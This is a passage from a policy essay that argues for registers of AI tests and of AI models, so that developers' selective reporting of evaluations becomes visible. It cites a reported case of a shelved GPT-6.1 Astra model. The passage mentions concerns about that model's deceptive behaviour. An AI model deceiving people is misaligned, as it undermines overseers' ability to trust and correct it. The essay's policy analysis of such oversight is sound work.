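But one visible decision isn't enough to show how often developers act this way. OpenAI confirmed the news only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and outsiders can't know whether the company would otherwise have announced it, or how many other models or tests had poor results. Turner and colleagues could identify the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had a full list, but nobody outside an AI developer has such a list. Carro and colleagues point out that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little on why they chose their tests, or whether they ran others they did not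 report.

A register would also have shown what "the bar" was and when OpenAI set it. If the company had registered a limit on deceptive behaviour before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, readers could check whether it applied the same limit to GPT-6.2 Astra. The reported concerns were about how the model behaved, not about a dangerous capability such as hacking, so a register that covered only capability tests would have missed this case.

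### Registers of models

Several proposed AI registers would list models rather than tests. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers be required to register frontier models with a national government before releasing them to the public. Each entry would include the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security measures, its functions and the results of the developer's own tests. The register would be confidential and would not involve a licence or compulsory safety standards.

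McKernon and colleagues also suggest two ways to enforce the registration of frontier models, and a register of tests could use both. Companies that use a frontier model would have to check that its developer had registered it, so an unregistered model would lose customers. Fines based on a percentage of annual turnover would back up this check.

Officials could use a register of models to see which models are on the market and who is responsible for each. The register would not stop selective reporting, because developers would submit their test results after seeing them. It would also omit any model that a developer shelved or kept for its own staff, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, because the duty to register begins with public release.

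The two kinds of register would work best together. If every test entry included the model's registration number, an official could find models on sale with no registered tests, and registered tests with no results. To cover shelved models too, developers would need to get a number for each model before its first scored test, whether or not they planned to release it.
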